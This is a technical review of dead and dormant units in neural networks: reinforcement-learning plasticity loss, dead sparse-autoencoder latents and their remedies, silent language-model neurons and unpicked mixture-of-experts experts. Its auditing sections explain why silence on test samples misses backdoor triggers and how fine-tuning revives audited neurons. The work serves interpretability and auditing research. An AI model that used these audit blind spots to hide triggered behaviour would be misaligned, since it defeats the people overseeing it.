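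BRO-net is a larger agent whose layers include normalisation and connections that bypass some of the layers. When it was trained to make a simulated dog walk, ReDo reset many neurons that still had large gradients and missed many that had almost none. Resets based on the GraMa score improved performance more than ReDo did across four such control tasks. In a plain ReLU image classifier, the two methods helped about equally.

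He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reset a neuron only when both its activation and its gradient are low. They use the gradient of the network's outputs rather than of the loss, because the loss gradient can also vanish when the network already fits the data. In an agent that chooses the picture quality of streamed video, the method improved a measure of viewers' experience by 178 per cent when the connection alternated between fast and slow, but by only 1.6 per cent on recordings of real connections.

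A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every input in the sample has zero activation, zero contribution utility and zero gradient for its incoming weights. Methods based on these three measures give different results for neurons with low but nonzero activity, and for neurons with other activation functions.

### Cause or symptom

Resets often help, but they also change the network in other ways, so their success does not show that dormant units cause plasticity loss. In a more direct comparison, Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN agent until it had many dormant neurons, then trained both it and a fresh network to imitate a stronger agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse and gained more dormant neurons. But the two networks also differed in weight size and everything else that training had changed.

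*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that the percentage of dead units rose over time in every network trained with ordinary backpropagation, and that methods that kept units alive greatly reduced plasticity loss. It concludes that dead units are one cause of that loss. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ma, Li and colleagues found that dormancy rose as gradients collapsed in ordinary large networks, and that resets restored learning. When they removed a random portion of the weights before training, dormancy stayed low and resets no longer helped. But removing weights also limited the growth of the remaining weights and reduced conflicts between the gradients from different inputs, so the experiment can't show that dormancy itself caused the loss of learning.

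The main evidence against dead units as the cause of plasticity loss comes from Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. They trained 128 DQN agents on image-classification tasks recast as games. Every 5,000 steps they copied the network, trained the copy for 2,000 steps on new random targets, and used the copy's remaining error to measure plasticity. They reasoned that if dead units were the cause, networks with more of them should be less plastic in every setting. The correlation was weak, and its sign depended on the game's reward scheme. The same was true of three other proposed causes, including the size of the weights. Plasticity loss also often occurred in networks without saturated units. This fits Norton's finding that some agents with very few live units still played well.

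Dead units cannot explain all plasticity loss, because their correlation with it changes sign, but they may still cause it in particular cases. In one example from the same paper, a small network memorised random labels for images of digits and then had to learn a new set. The Adam optimiser divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, and the first average adapts faster. Just after the labels changed, the gradients grew, and the first average rose while the second was still small. The resulting oversized steps stopped most of the ReLU units from firing, and the network then failed at a task that a fresh one could learn perfectly. Making the second average adapt faster and adding a larger constant to the divisor prevented the collapse.

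Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, argue that plasticity loss has several independent causes. Besides dead units, they identify ReLU units whose pre-activations are always positive. Such a unit passes its pre-activation on unchanged, so it still receives gradients but adds no nonlinearity, and a count of silent units misses it. A network can also become harder to train when its weights grow or its targets have a large average value. In one experiment, networks that had learned to predict numbers far from zero were slower to learn new targets, even though the first task had never changed.

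They call their approach to prevention a "Swiss cheese model" because each safeguard has holes that another may cover. They recommend combining weight decay with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This combination kept plasticity loss negligible in a variety of artificial tasks.

In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lillo and Cheney (2025) trained an image classifier on a sequence of new classes and varied the slope of its activation function for negative inputs. Their definition of "dead" included units whose contribution was negligible compared with the rest of the layer. The fraction of dead units had a correlation of r = −0.51 with accuracy, so it accounted statistically for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. The correlation between dead units and the size of the gradients was only −0.11.

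At slopes near zero, about 45 per cent of units were dead and accuracy was low. Accuracy was highest at slopes between about 0.6 and 0.9. It fell again closer to 1, where few units were dead but training became unstable, so dead units aren't the only thing that can lower accuracy. The slope affects both the dead fraction and the rest of training, so the correlation doesn't show how much harm the dead units did by themselves.

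*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), describes dormant neurons as one of the most prominent signs of plasticity loss, but says it is unclear whether they cause it or only accompany it. On the evidence so far, a network cannot learn when nearly all its units are dead, but it can also lose plasticity when few are. An auditor therefore can't infer from the number of silent units how easily further training would change a model.

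### Dormancy depends on the inputs

Each of these scores averages over a set of inputs, so a different set can give a different list of dormant neurons. He and Liu raise this objection to the dormancy score, but their own score, which adds a gradient condition, has the same problem because it averages over the same inputs.

Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant neurons with batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024 inputs. This suggests that a small batch is enough to estimate the percentage for one kind of data, but it is weak evidence about other kinds. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, tests for dead neurons across different kinds of data in Rnj-1, an open-weight language model. Over 99 per cent of the neurons it identified as dead were dead on all four of its datasets, which covered code, mathematics and ordinary text. Most of them were in the early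 layers, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of neurons beyond the tenth layer were dead.

In at least one language model, the list of dead neurons hardly depends on which ordinary text the researchers use. However, the paper's criteria combine small activations with a separate measure called leverage, so neurons that meet them may still have fired. The four datasets also contain only ordinary material, so they don't test the unusual inputs that might trigger hidden behaviour.

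### Revival after an audit

An audit examines one checkpoint, a saved set of weights. If training continues, neurons that were silent in the audit may start to fire, even if the auditor had proved that they were dead.

The earlier two-neuron example shows how. The output was f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 10), and the layer before it kept x between 0 and an upper limit b, so the right-hand neuron could never fire. This limit is a weight in the earlier layer, and it was set to 9. For large raw inputs, x equals b and the network outputs 9. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model to output 12 on those inputs, and only b can change. Gradient descent raises b because the left-hand neuron is active and passes a gradient back. Once b exceeds 10, the right-hand neuron starts to fire. The output reaches 12 when b is 10⅓, and the right-hand neuron supplies 1⅔ of it even though its own weights never changed.

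In this case the auditor's record of the neuron's threshold and slope is still correct, and only the claim that x can't reach the threshold is now false. After a ReDo reset, the record is also out of date, because the neuron has new random incoming weights and its outgoing weights will depend on further training.

How often silent units restart without a reset varies widely. Liu and colleagues picked 1,000 neurons with very low gradient scores early in one agent's training, and none later rose above the threshold. In He and Liu's video-streaming agent, most neurons that became dormant stayed dormant. But many silent units restarted in the last layer of Wild and Anderson's language model and in Norton's Pong agents with a trained encoder.

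Lillo and Cheney studied recovery after a temporary disturbance. Every ten passes through the data, they multiplied all pre-activations by a fixed factor for one pass. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which can saturate at both ends, failed to recover in about half the runs, compared with about 13 per cent for networks with leaky versions of ReLU. Many language models use smoother activation functions, such as GELU, which like leaky ReLU let a small gradient through for moderately negative pre-activations, so training can still adjust a quiet neuron that would be frozen under ReLU.

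Developers can also build revival into the training of a language model. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty that encourages zeros, which left some neurons dead. After every training step, the researchers shrank the incoming weights of any neuron that was always off and added random noise to them. This almost entirely prevented dead neurons from building up and did not noticeably slow training.

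No known study directly tests whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning revives silent neurons in an already trained language model, and the nearest evidence is indirect. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's parameters, even when it is free to change all of them. Changing so few parameters could still revive a silent neuron, as changing one earlier weight did in the two-neuron example. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compares models before and after such training on mathematical problems, and finds stronger and more varied internal activity afterward. The extra activity could come entirely from neurons that were already firing.

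A simple test would show directly whether fine-tuning reactivates silent neurons. Researchers could list the neurons that are silent on a fixed sample of text, fine-tune the model, and run the same sample again. Any listed neuron that now fires does so because the weights changed. Researchers would need to track individual neurons, since the total would stay the same if as many fell silent as restarted. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) already uses the dormancy score while fine-tuning a language model, so the measurements are practical. Until someone runs such a test, auditors have no good estimate of how many silent neurons fine-tuning will reactivate, and would have to check them again on the new weights.

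## How entries in a sparse dictionary stop firing and how they are revived

A latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), like a ReLU neuron, can stop firing because its pre-activation is negative on every input. In SAEs that let only the largest few latents fire at once, a latent with a positive pre-activation can also fail to fire because others are always larger. Some remedies that help with one of these problems do little for the other.

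### Always negative or always outranked

Many current SAEs keep only the k largest pre-activations on each input, a rule called TopK. Suppose k is 2 and four latents have pre-activations of 9, 7, 3 and −2 on one input and 8, 6, 4 and −5 on another. Only the first two latents fire. The third would fire if k were 3. The fourth would stay silent at any k, because these SAEs usually also apply ReLU. Simon and colleagues call these conditions "dead-by-TopK" and "dead-by-ReLU", but "outranked" and "always negative" are plainer names.

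A latent in either condition adds nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder weights get no gradient. Latents compete less strongly in other designs. An SAE with an L1 penalty (the λ‖z‖₁ term in the earlier formula) has no fixed limit on how many latents fire, but the penalty pushes weak ones towards zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent fires only when its pre-activation exceeds its own threshold.

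### The share of latents that start out silent

Simon and colleagues found that most latents in the affected SAEs were silent before training began, although they had expected very large activations to disrupt training gradually. They explain this using the offset γ, the distance of the activations' mean from zero divided by their spread. When the biases are zero, a latent's pre-activation, like a neuron's, is the sum of a constant shift, w·μ, and a signal, w·(h − μ), that varies with the input.

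To work out how often the shift determines whether a latent fires, they treat w as a random unit vector in d dimensions. The projection of a fixed vector onto w is then approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of the vector's length divided by √d. Across latents, the shift therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, where ‖σ‖ is the spread of the activations.

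A latent with a negative shift fires only if the signal on some input is large enough to overcome it. In a sample of N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. A latent is thus always negative if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing that limit by the standard deviation of the shift gives −C/γ, so the expected share of such latents is

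P(always negative) = Φ(−C/γ).

The dimension d cancels, which is why the same formula can apply to models of very different widths.

In a TopK SAE, a latent has to clear a higher bar than zero. When the offset is large, the shifts differ from one latent to another by much more than the signal can change them, so nearly the same k latents win on every input. These are the k latents with the largest shifts. If the dictionary has n latents (the earlier SAE equations used m), the bar lies t_k standard deviations up the distribution of shifts, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Putting this bar in place of zero gives

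P(never in the top k) = Φ(t_k − C/γ).

This share includes the always-negative latents, since they can't clear a positive bar either.

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At an offset of 5, C/γ is 0.85, so the formulas predict that about 20 per cent of latents are always negative and about 94 per cent never reach the top 64. At an offset of 15, C/γ is 0.28 and the shares rise to about 39 and 98 per cent. As the offset grows further, the share that is always negative approaches 50 per cent, as it does for ordinary neurons, and the share that never reaches the top 64 approaches 99.2 per cent, the limit at which the same 64 latents fire every time.

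The number of inputs in the sample also matters, but not much. At an offset of 5, the predicted share of always-negative latents is 27 per cent for a sample of 1,000 inputs and 17 per cent for a million. In the real models that Simon and colleagues checked, the share of dead latents levelled off at about 100,000 inputs.

### How well the formulas fit

The first test of the formulas used artificial activations, built from 100 known directions with a constant added to one coordinate. Raising the constant increased the offset, and the share of silent latents rose with it. The formula for always-negative latents matched the results closely, and the one for TopK became accurate once the offset exceeded about 3.

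The main test used 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between the offset and the share of silent latents was 0.82 for always-negative latents and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k. These correlations are strong for formulas with no fitted constants. They show that layers with larger offsets tend to have more silent latents, but they don't show that the predicted percentages are exact.

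The results also depend on how researchers measure the offset. Simon and colleagues first rescaled each activation to a standard size, because a few very large activations can inflate the spread without changing which latents rank highest. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B had the wrong sign (−0.61). The rescaling is reasonable because, when the biases are zero, multiplying an activation by a positive number changes neither the order nor the signs of the pre-activations.

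The formula for always-negative latents predicted too many of them in some layers of ESM3, a protein model. It assumes that the signal is normally distributed, which would put the largest value in 100,000 inputs about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. In one ESM3 layer, the largest value was typically about 8 standard deviations from the mean. As a result, some latents that the formula predicted would never fire did fire on a few extreme inputs.

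All these figures describe SAEs before training. After training with identical settings, an SAE on GPT-2 had almost no dead latents, while 72 per cent were dead in an SAE on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. An appendix to the same paper gives the AlphaFold3 figure after training as 98 per cent and does not explain the discrepancy. In ESM3, the share of dead latents was over 80 per cent in early layers and under 20 per cent in later ones.

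### Why training revives some latents and not others

Many SAEs have a shared bias b, which they subtract from the activation before encoding and add back after decoding:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

A silent latent's entry in b_enc gets no gradient, like a silent neuron's bias. But b is also part of the output, so it gets a gradient even from inputs on which the latent is silent. If training moves b to the mean activation μ, the shift disappears for every latent.

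To see how much this helps, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations with an offset of 20. Most outranked latents revived within about 200,000 steps, even with b fixed. The latents that had outranked them learned to reconstruct the mean and then became less active, which lowered the activation the others needed to fire. Latents that had been negative from the start never revived with b fixed. When b could change, they revived slowly, and some were still not firing after 2 million steps.

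The shared bias, b, learns slowly for two reasons. First, the effect of changing an encoder weight is proportional to the size of the input, while the effect of changing b is not, so the weights adapt to a large mean much faster. Second, once the weights have adapted, little error is left to move b. In one experiment with every weight frozen, b moved 99 per cent of the way to the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it moved about 87 per cent of the way in a million steps. At offsets of 30 and above, it moved only 50 to 70 per cent of the way in 2 million steps, and 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still silent.

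Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and one ESM3 layer both had an offset of about 15, and both started with about 98 per cent of latents silent, but AlphaFold3's mean was 160 times as large. After the same amount of training, 98 per cent of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3's SAE, compared with 83 per cent in the ESM3 layer's.

Training can also drive the pre-activations of outranked latents negative. When the leading latents become less active, the pressure that lowers their pre-activations also pushes those of some outranked latents below zero. In an SAE on one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of outranked latents fell by 79 percentage points early in training while the share of always-negative ones rose by 76. The total share of silent latents hardly changed, but they had become much harder to revive.

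### Mean-centring and the deaths it does not prevent

Developers can set b to the mean before training starts instead of waiting for it to be learned. This is called mean-centring, and it has the same effect as subtracting the average screen in Norton's Pong agents. Mean-centring cut the share of latents silent at the start from 83 per cent to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3. On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75 per cent of latents were dead after training without centring, compared with almost none when centring was used.

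The extra latents were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent could detect well. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents detected 100 of them, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents detected 73, so the activations did contain information about concepts that the uncentred SAE missed.

The choice of centre matters in some models because a few very large activations can pull the mean far from the typical activation. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, centring on the mean raised the share of silent latents at the start of training from 58 to 92 per cent. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced the share to zero.

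Centring does not help when the activations vary in very few directions (are "low-rank"). In Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 perpendicular directions accounted for 99 per cent of the variance. Latents that happened to line up with those four varied most and filled nearly every place in the top k. Even after centring, 73 per cent of latents were silent at the start of training and about 58 per cent at the end. The early layers of several other models had a milder form of the problem.

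PCA whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, left no latents silent at the start in any model tested. But it also gives directions that barely vary as much weight in the SAE's training as those that vary most, so the SAE may learn a different dictionary. Simon and colleagues describe an alternative from Wang and colleagues, who had linked dead latents to low-rank outputs from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. This method leaves the activations unchanged and starts the latents in the directions with the most variance. On Evo1, it prevented dead latents only when all the latents started in one or two directions, which removes the benefit of having a large dictionary.

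Training settings can also cause latents to die. On centred Stable Diffusion activations, where no latents were dead at the start, the strongest L1 penalty left about 80 per cent dead. Very high learning rates had a similar effect on artificial data. Avoiding dead latents can also coincide with a loss of sparsity. Centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, but more than 640 latents fired on each input instead of the intended 64.

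### Feature starvation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace dead latents to the dictionary instead of the mean. For a fixed dictionary D, the ideal sparse code for an activation h is the z that minimises

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Finding the best sparse code usually takes many steps of calculation, but an SAE's encoder has to approximate it in one. This is hard when many dictionary directions are nearly parallel, because a tiny change in the input h can then switch the best code from one direction to another. A single-layer encoder can't reproduce these jumps. Some latents end up with negative pre-activations and get no gradient, which the paper calls feature starvation.

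It measures the instability with a quantity that grows roughly as

‖D_offᵀ D_on‖ / λ_min(D_onᵀ D_on),

where D_on contains the directions active on an input and D_off the rest. The numerator measures how much the two sets overlap. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between active directions, and it approaches zero as one of them becomes redundant.

Chaudhry and colleagues propose adding a penalty on squared activations and giving each latent its own L1 weight. They compared this design with TopK on a middle layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, without any method for reviving latents. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, TopK left 80 to 88 per cent dead, and their design left 39 to 55 per cent dead. However, their SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 20 per cent of the variance with about 32 latents active per input, against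 51 per cent for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining dead latents needed more training data, since training used only about 400 million tokens.

Results on a smaller model, Pythia 70M, were mixed. With about 32 active latents, the new design reduced the share of dead latents from 13.9 to 1.3 per cent, but with about 16, 6.6 per cent of its latents were dead, compared with 2.3 per cent for TopK. It is also unclear why the method works. One passage in the paper attributes its success to heavier penalties on very active latents, but the paper's formula gives those latents lighter L1 weights. The squared penalty, which is greatest for large activations, may explain more of the effect.

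The most direct evidence for the theory comes from artificial data. Chaudhry and colleagues built each activation from 16 of 1,024 known directions. All the designs worked reasonably well when the directions were unrelated, but when every direction shared a large common component, about 98 per cent of TopK latents died, compared with 41 per cent of those in the new design.

But the common component may also have created a large offset. Suppose each of the 16 active directions has strength 1. Each contributes √0.9, or about 0.95, along the common component, for a total of about 15. The parts that vary between inputs have a combined length of about √(16 × 0.1), or 1.3, so the offset, which is the ratio of the two, is about 12. For k = 16 and n = 1,024, Simon and colleagues' formula predicts that 96 per cent of latents start out silent, which is close to the result for TopK. More variable strengths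 would lower the offset, and strengths with random signs would largely remove it. The encoder formula in the paper subtracts no mean, so the experiment may reflect the offset as much as the overlap between directions. Repeating it on centred activations would help separate the two effects.

### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Researchers found ways to restart dead latents during training before they understood these causes. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Resampling resembles ReDo, except that ReDo draws the new incoming weights at random. Because resampling replaces the weights, it can in principle help both outranked and always-negative latents. Simon and colleagues tested ghost gradients and AuxK at high offsets, but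 not resampling, so it is unclear how well resampling works there.

Resampling can also destroy a useful latent that rarely fires. If a latent responds to something that appears once in every 20 million tokens, and the training code resamples any latent that has been silent for 10 million, the latent will lose its weights before its next chance to fire. For an auditor looking for rare behaviour, losing that latent could be worse than having an unused entry in the dictionary.

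Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced ghost gradients, which try to revive dead latents without reinitializing their weights. The SAE makes an extra reconstruction from its dead latents, using the exponential of each pre-activation in place of ReLU. The exponential is never exactly zero, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. But the exponential shrinks quickly, from 0.37 at a pre-activation of −1 to 0.00005 at −10. Simon and colleagues suspect this is why, in their tests, ghost gradients did not fix deaths caused by a large offset. On some models, ghost gradients did partly help with deaths that arose during training.

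Anthropic soon moved away from ghost gradients. A follow-up in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, reported a big improvement on one-layer models but little difference on larger ones. It also disclosed that a bug had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and that this had lowered the training loss. A later post there reported that other changes to training had superseded several earlier interventions. By the time the journal published a fuller training recipe, the team used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1 per cent of its latents were dead at the end of training. In that recipe, the L1 penalty rises from zero to full strength over the first 5 per cent of training.

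AuxK, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, asks the dead latents to explain what the rest of the SAE missed. It works as follows:

1. Mark every latent that has been silent for a set period, typically 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the ordinary reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ.
3. Take the marked latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and use them to build an estimate ê of that error.
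4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss, with a small weight such as 1/32.

AuxK adds only about 10 per cent to training compute. It gives a gradient to outranked latents but not to always-negative ones, because it applies ReLU before building ê. Simon and colleagues found that it didn't speed up training of the shared bias either. It helped mainly by keeping outranked latents above zero while the leading latents became less active. This made a large difference at offsets between 10 and 20, but little at 30 and above, because most of the always-negative latents there had been negative from the start. On the middle layer of ESM3, AuxK cut the share of dead latents from about 75 per cent to 25 per cent, while centring cut it to nearly zero.

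AuxK did much better in the work that introduced it, where only 7 per cent of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million trained on GPT-4. But those SAEs started with the shared bias at the geometric median of the activations, so AuxK did not have to deal with a large offset. Each latent's encoder weights also started in the same direction as its decoder column, which by itself greatly reduced the number of dead latents.

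Papers do not always use the names of these methods consistently. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss called "Ghost Grad", but its formula is that of AuxK. The loss prevented a large rise in dead latents in an SAE on GPT-2, and the SAE became better at distinguishing different meanings of the same word.

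Newer methods act on pre-activations more directly. The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* documents a software library with a loss that raises the pre-activations of silent latents before the activation function can set them to zero, so it should also reach latents whose pre-activations are always negative. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) proposes a preventive approach. As Simon and colleagues describe it, this approach initializes each latent's bias so that the latent fires at a chosen rate, which compensates for the mean without subtracting it.

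### Published death rates

The table compares death rates from several of these studies. Its figure for Claude 3 Sonnet comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which reports that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in a dictionary trained by Templeton and colleagues (2024) were live.

| Model | Latents | Design or remedy | Dead latents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 million | TopK, no remedy | up to 90% | *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* |
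| GPT-4 | 16 million | TopK, AuxK and aligned starting weights | 7% | *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | L1 penalty | 65% | Templeton and colleagues |
| ESM3, middle layer | 8,192 | TopK, no remedy | about 75% | Simon and colleagues |
| ESM3, middle layer | 8,192 | TopK and AuxK | about 25% | Simon and colleagues |
| ESM3, middle layer | 8,192 | TopK and mean-centring | near 0% | Simon and colleagues |
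| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | TopK, no remedy | 80–88% | Chaudhry and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | L1 and squared penalties | 39–55% | Chaudhry and colleagues |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because not every study uses the 10-million-token rule of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Minegishi and colleagues call a latent dead after 1,000 training steps without firing. Simon and colleagues use 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 new ones for the final count. In the Kempner Institute's library, a latent counts as dead after a single batch without firing. A short period makes sense for deciding which latents to revive, but it will wrongly count many rarely firing latents as dead.

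Even over a long counting period, latents that still fire can be counted as dead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features and counted dead latents over a million samples. Two of the designs, both variants of TopK, had many dead latents when they allowed only about 15 to fire per input. These latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to be counted as alive over that period. An auditor who deleted them would have removed working parts of the dictionary, though probably not very good ones, since even a latent that tracked one of the rarest features, which appeared in roughly one sample in 2,000, would have fired about 500 times in a million. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that training had settled on a poor solution.

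### Dead latents and unused parts of the model

A high death rate may mean that the model has fewer features than the dictionary has entries. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* suggests something similar for agents trained on a simple task. SAEs trained on the most effective agents tended to have a consistent number of dead latents, so the number of live latents may reflect how many features the task needs.

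This may be true of some small models, but a consistent count is weak evidence for it. Norton withdrew a similar conclusion about Atari agents because the number of live units depended heavily on the offset. Effective agents might simply have similar offsets. The explanation would be more convincing if the number of live latents stayed the same after centring and in dictionaries of different sizes.

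In other models, the number of dead latents clearly depends on the SAE. On GPT-2, almost no latents died with a dictionary of 8,192, but up to 90 per cent did with a dictionary of 2 million and no measures to prevent it. Part of that difference could arise because a model as small as GPT-2 has too few features to fill the larger dictionary. But AuxK and aligned starting weights revived most of the dead latents and improved the reconstruction, so at least some of them could still represent useful features.

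A shortage of features cannot explain the dead latents in SynthSAEBench, because the data had 16,384 true features and the SAEs had only 4,096 latents. The ESM3 results show the same thing in a real model, where centring revived latents and captured more biological concepts without changing the model. A high death rate can therefore result from the geometry of the activations and the way the SAE was trained, even when every neuron in the model is in use. Auditors can check for two of the known causes before they train an SAE by measuring the offset and the number of directions that carry most of the variance in a single batch of activations.

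## What silence on a test sample proves about a unit

If a neuron never fires on 20 million tokens, an auditor can conclude that it rarely fires on text of that kind. The sample can't show whether the neuron could ever fire, but the auditor can sometimes determine this from its weights. This distinction matters most when someone has trained a model to respond to a secret trigger, because a neuron that detects the trigger may be silent on every ordinary input.

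### Silent neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted silent neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models, which use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, Reddit comments, code and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never fired. The silent neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network, and almost every neuron in the second half fired at least once.

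Larger models had a higher share of silent neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mainly process words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so a large model can have a separate neuron for many of them. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that each responded almost exclusively to one to five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

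The silent neurons might therefore be detectors for words or phrases that did not appear in the sample, or they might be unable to fire at all. Voita and colleagues left this open. They found that in the layers with the most silent neurons, the other neurons also fired least often. This fits the idea of rare detectors, because if some neurons in a layer respond to uncommon words, others may well respond to even rarer ones. A detector for a word that appears once in 50 million tokens has a 67 per cent chance of staying silent through 20 million. But training can also silence neurons permanently, as the experiments on small networks showed, and OPT may contain both kinds.

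### Counts for newer models

Most newer language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so counting their dead neurons requires choosing a threshold. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, call a neuron dead if its output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 across a whole dataset. For ReLU, they require exact zeros. They examined the first, middle and last blocks of several models, using datasets of yes-or-no questions, online comments, everyday reasoning problems and film reviews.

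| Model | Activation function | Dead in first block | Dead in middle block | Dead in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The percentages hardly changed when Singh and Sajjad stored the weights at lower precision, as developers often do to save memory.

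They suspect that SiLU explains the low counts of dead neurons in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The threshold may account for part of those low counts. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −2 on every input. It outputs 0 with ReLU and about −0.05 with GELU, so it counts as dead under either function. With SiLU it outputs about −0.24, which is outside the band, so it counts as live even though its output never changes. A count near zero therefore doesn't show that every neuron in these models is useful.

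The threshold can also classify a neuron as silent when it does affect the next layer. In the gated MLP blocks that Llama, Mistral and Qwen use, the model multiplies the activation function's output by a second number before passing it on. If that number is large, an activation below the threshold can still have an effect.

Dead neurons are still common in some new ReLU models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* compares versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons in each MLP block. On a typical token, every neuron had a nonzero output with SiLU, but only 911 did with ReLU. When the researchers also penalised activity during training to make the model faster, the average fell to 29, and more than 30 per cent of neurons became permanently inactive. The penalised model scored 46.2 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks and the ordinary ReLU version scored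 46.4 per cent, so tests of this kind would not reveal the dead neurons.

A small sample can make silent units look far more common than they are. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the model BLOOMZ-7B the same questions in ten languages. For each question, they listed the neurons with no positive output in any language at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. On a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10 per cent of the listed neurons stayed inactive on every question.

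### Experts that the router never picks

Many current models use a mixture of experts, which replaces the MLP block with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, and its router picks four per token, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026). The model doesn't run the other 28 on that token, so if the router never picks an expert, none of that expert's neurons ever fire.

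Developers usually train the router to spread tokens across the experts, which makes completely unused experts less likely. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that changes to the training method of a small research model reduced dead experts from 30 to 32 per cent in early versions to none of 1,024 in the best one. When the researchers let that best model use only its top-ranked expert for each token, some experts went unused again, because they had only worked in combination with others.

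Few published studies count the experts that are never picked in large models, but some examine how unevenly routers use experts. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that, on a set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a long tail of experts with selection rates approaching zero. Which experts fall in such a tail depends on the subject. *MobileMoE* (2026), which describes a family of models for phones and similar devices, found that code, mathematics and general knowledge activated different sets of experts, and that more experts came into use during the later stages of training.

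An expert can also be in regular use and do almost nothing. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 60-billion-parameter model with 768 experts per layer. The usual measures of how evenly the router spread its tokens looked healthy, but the expert weights in the lower layers had shrunk to around a tenth of those in higher layers. Switching off every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's performance. They also report similar collapsed layers in several released models, including Qwen3.5 and MiMo-v2.5-pro. Records of which experts the router picked would not have shown the collapse.

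An auditor can learn what an unpicked expert would do by running it anyway. Tools that compress models already do this, because their small samples of text leave some experts unused. The documentation for LLM Compressor, a tool from the vLLM project, describes sending every token through every expert but passing on only the outputs of the experts the router picked. This shows how an expert would respond to a token, but not which tokens would lead the router to pick that expert.

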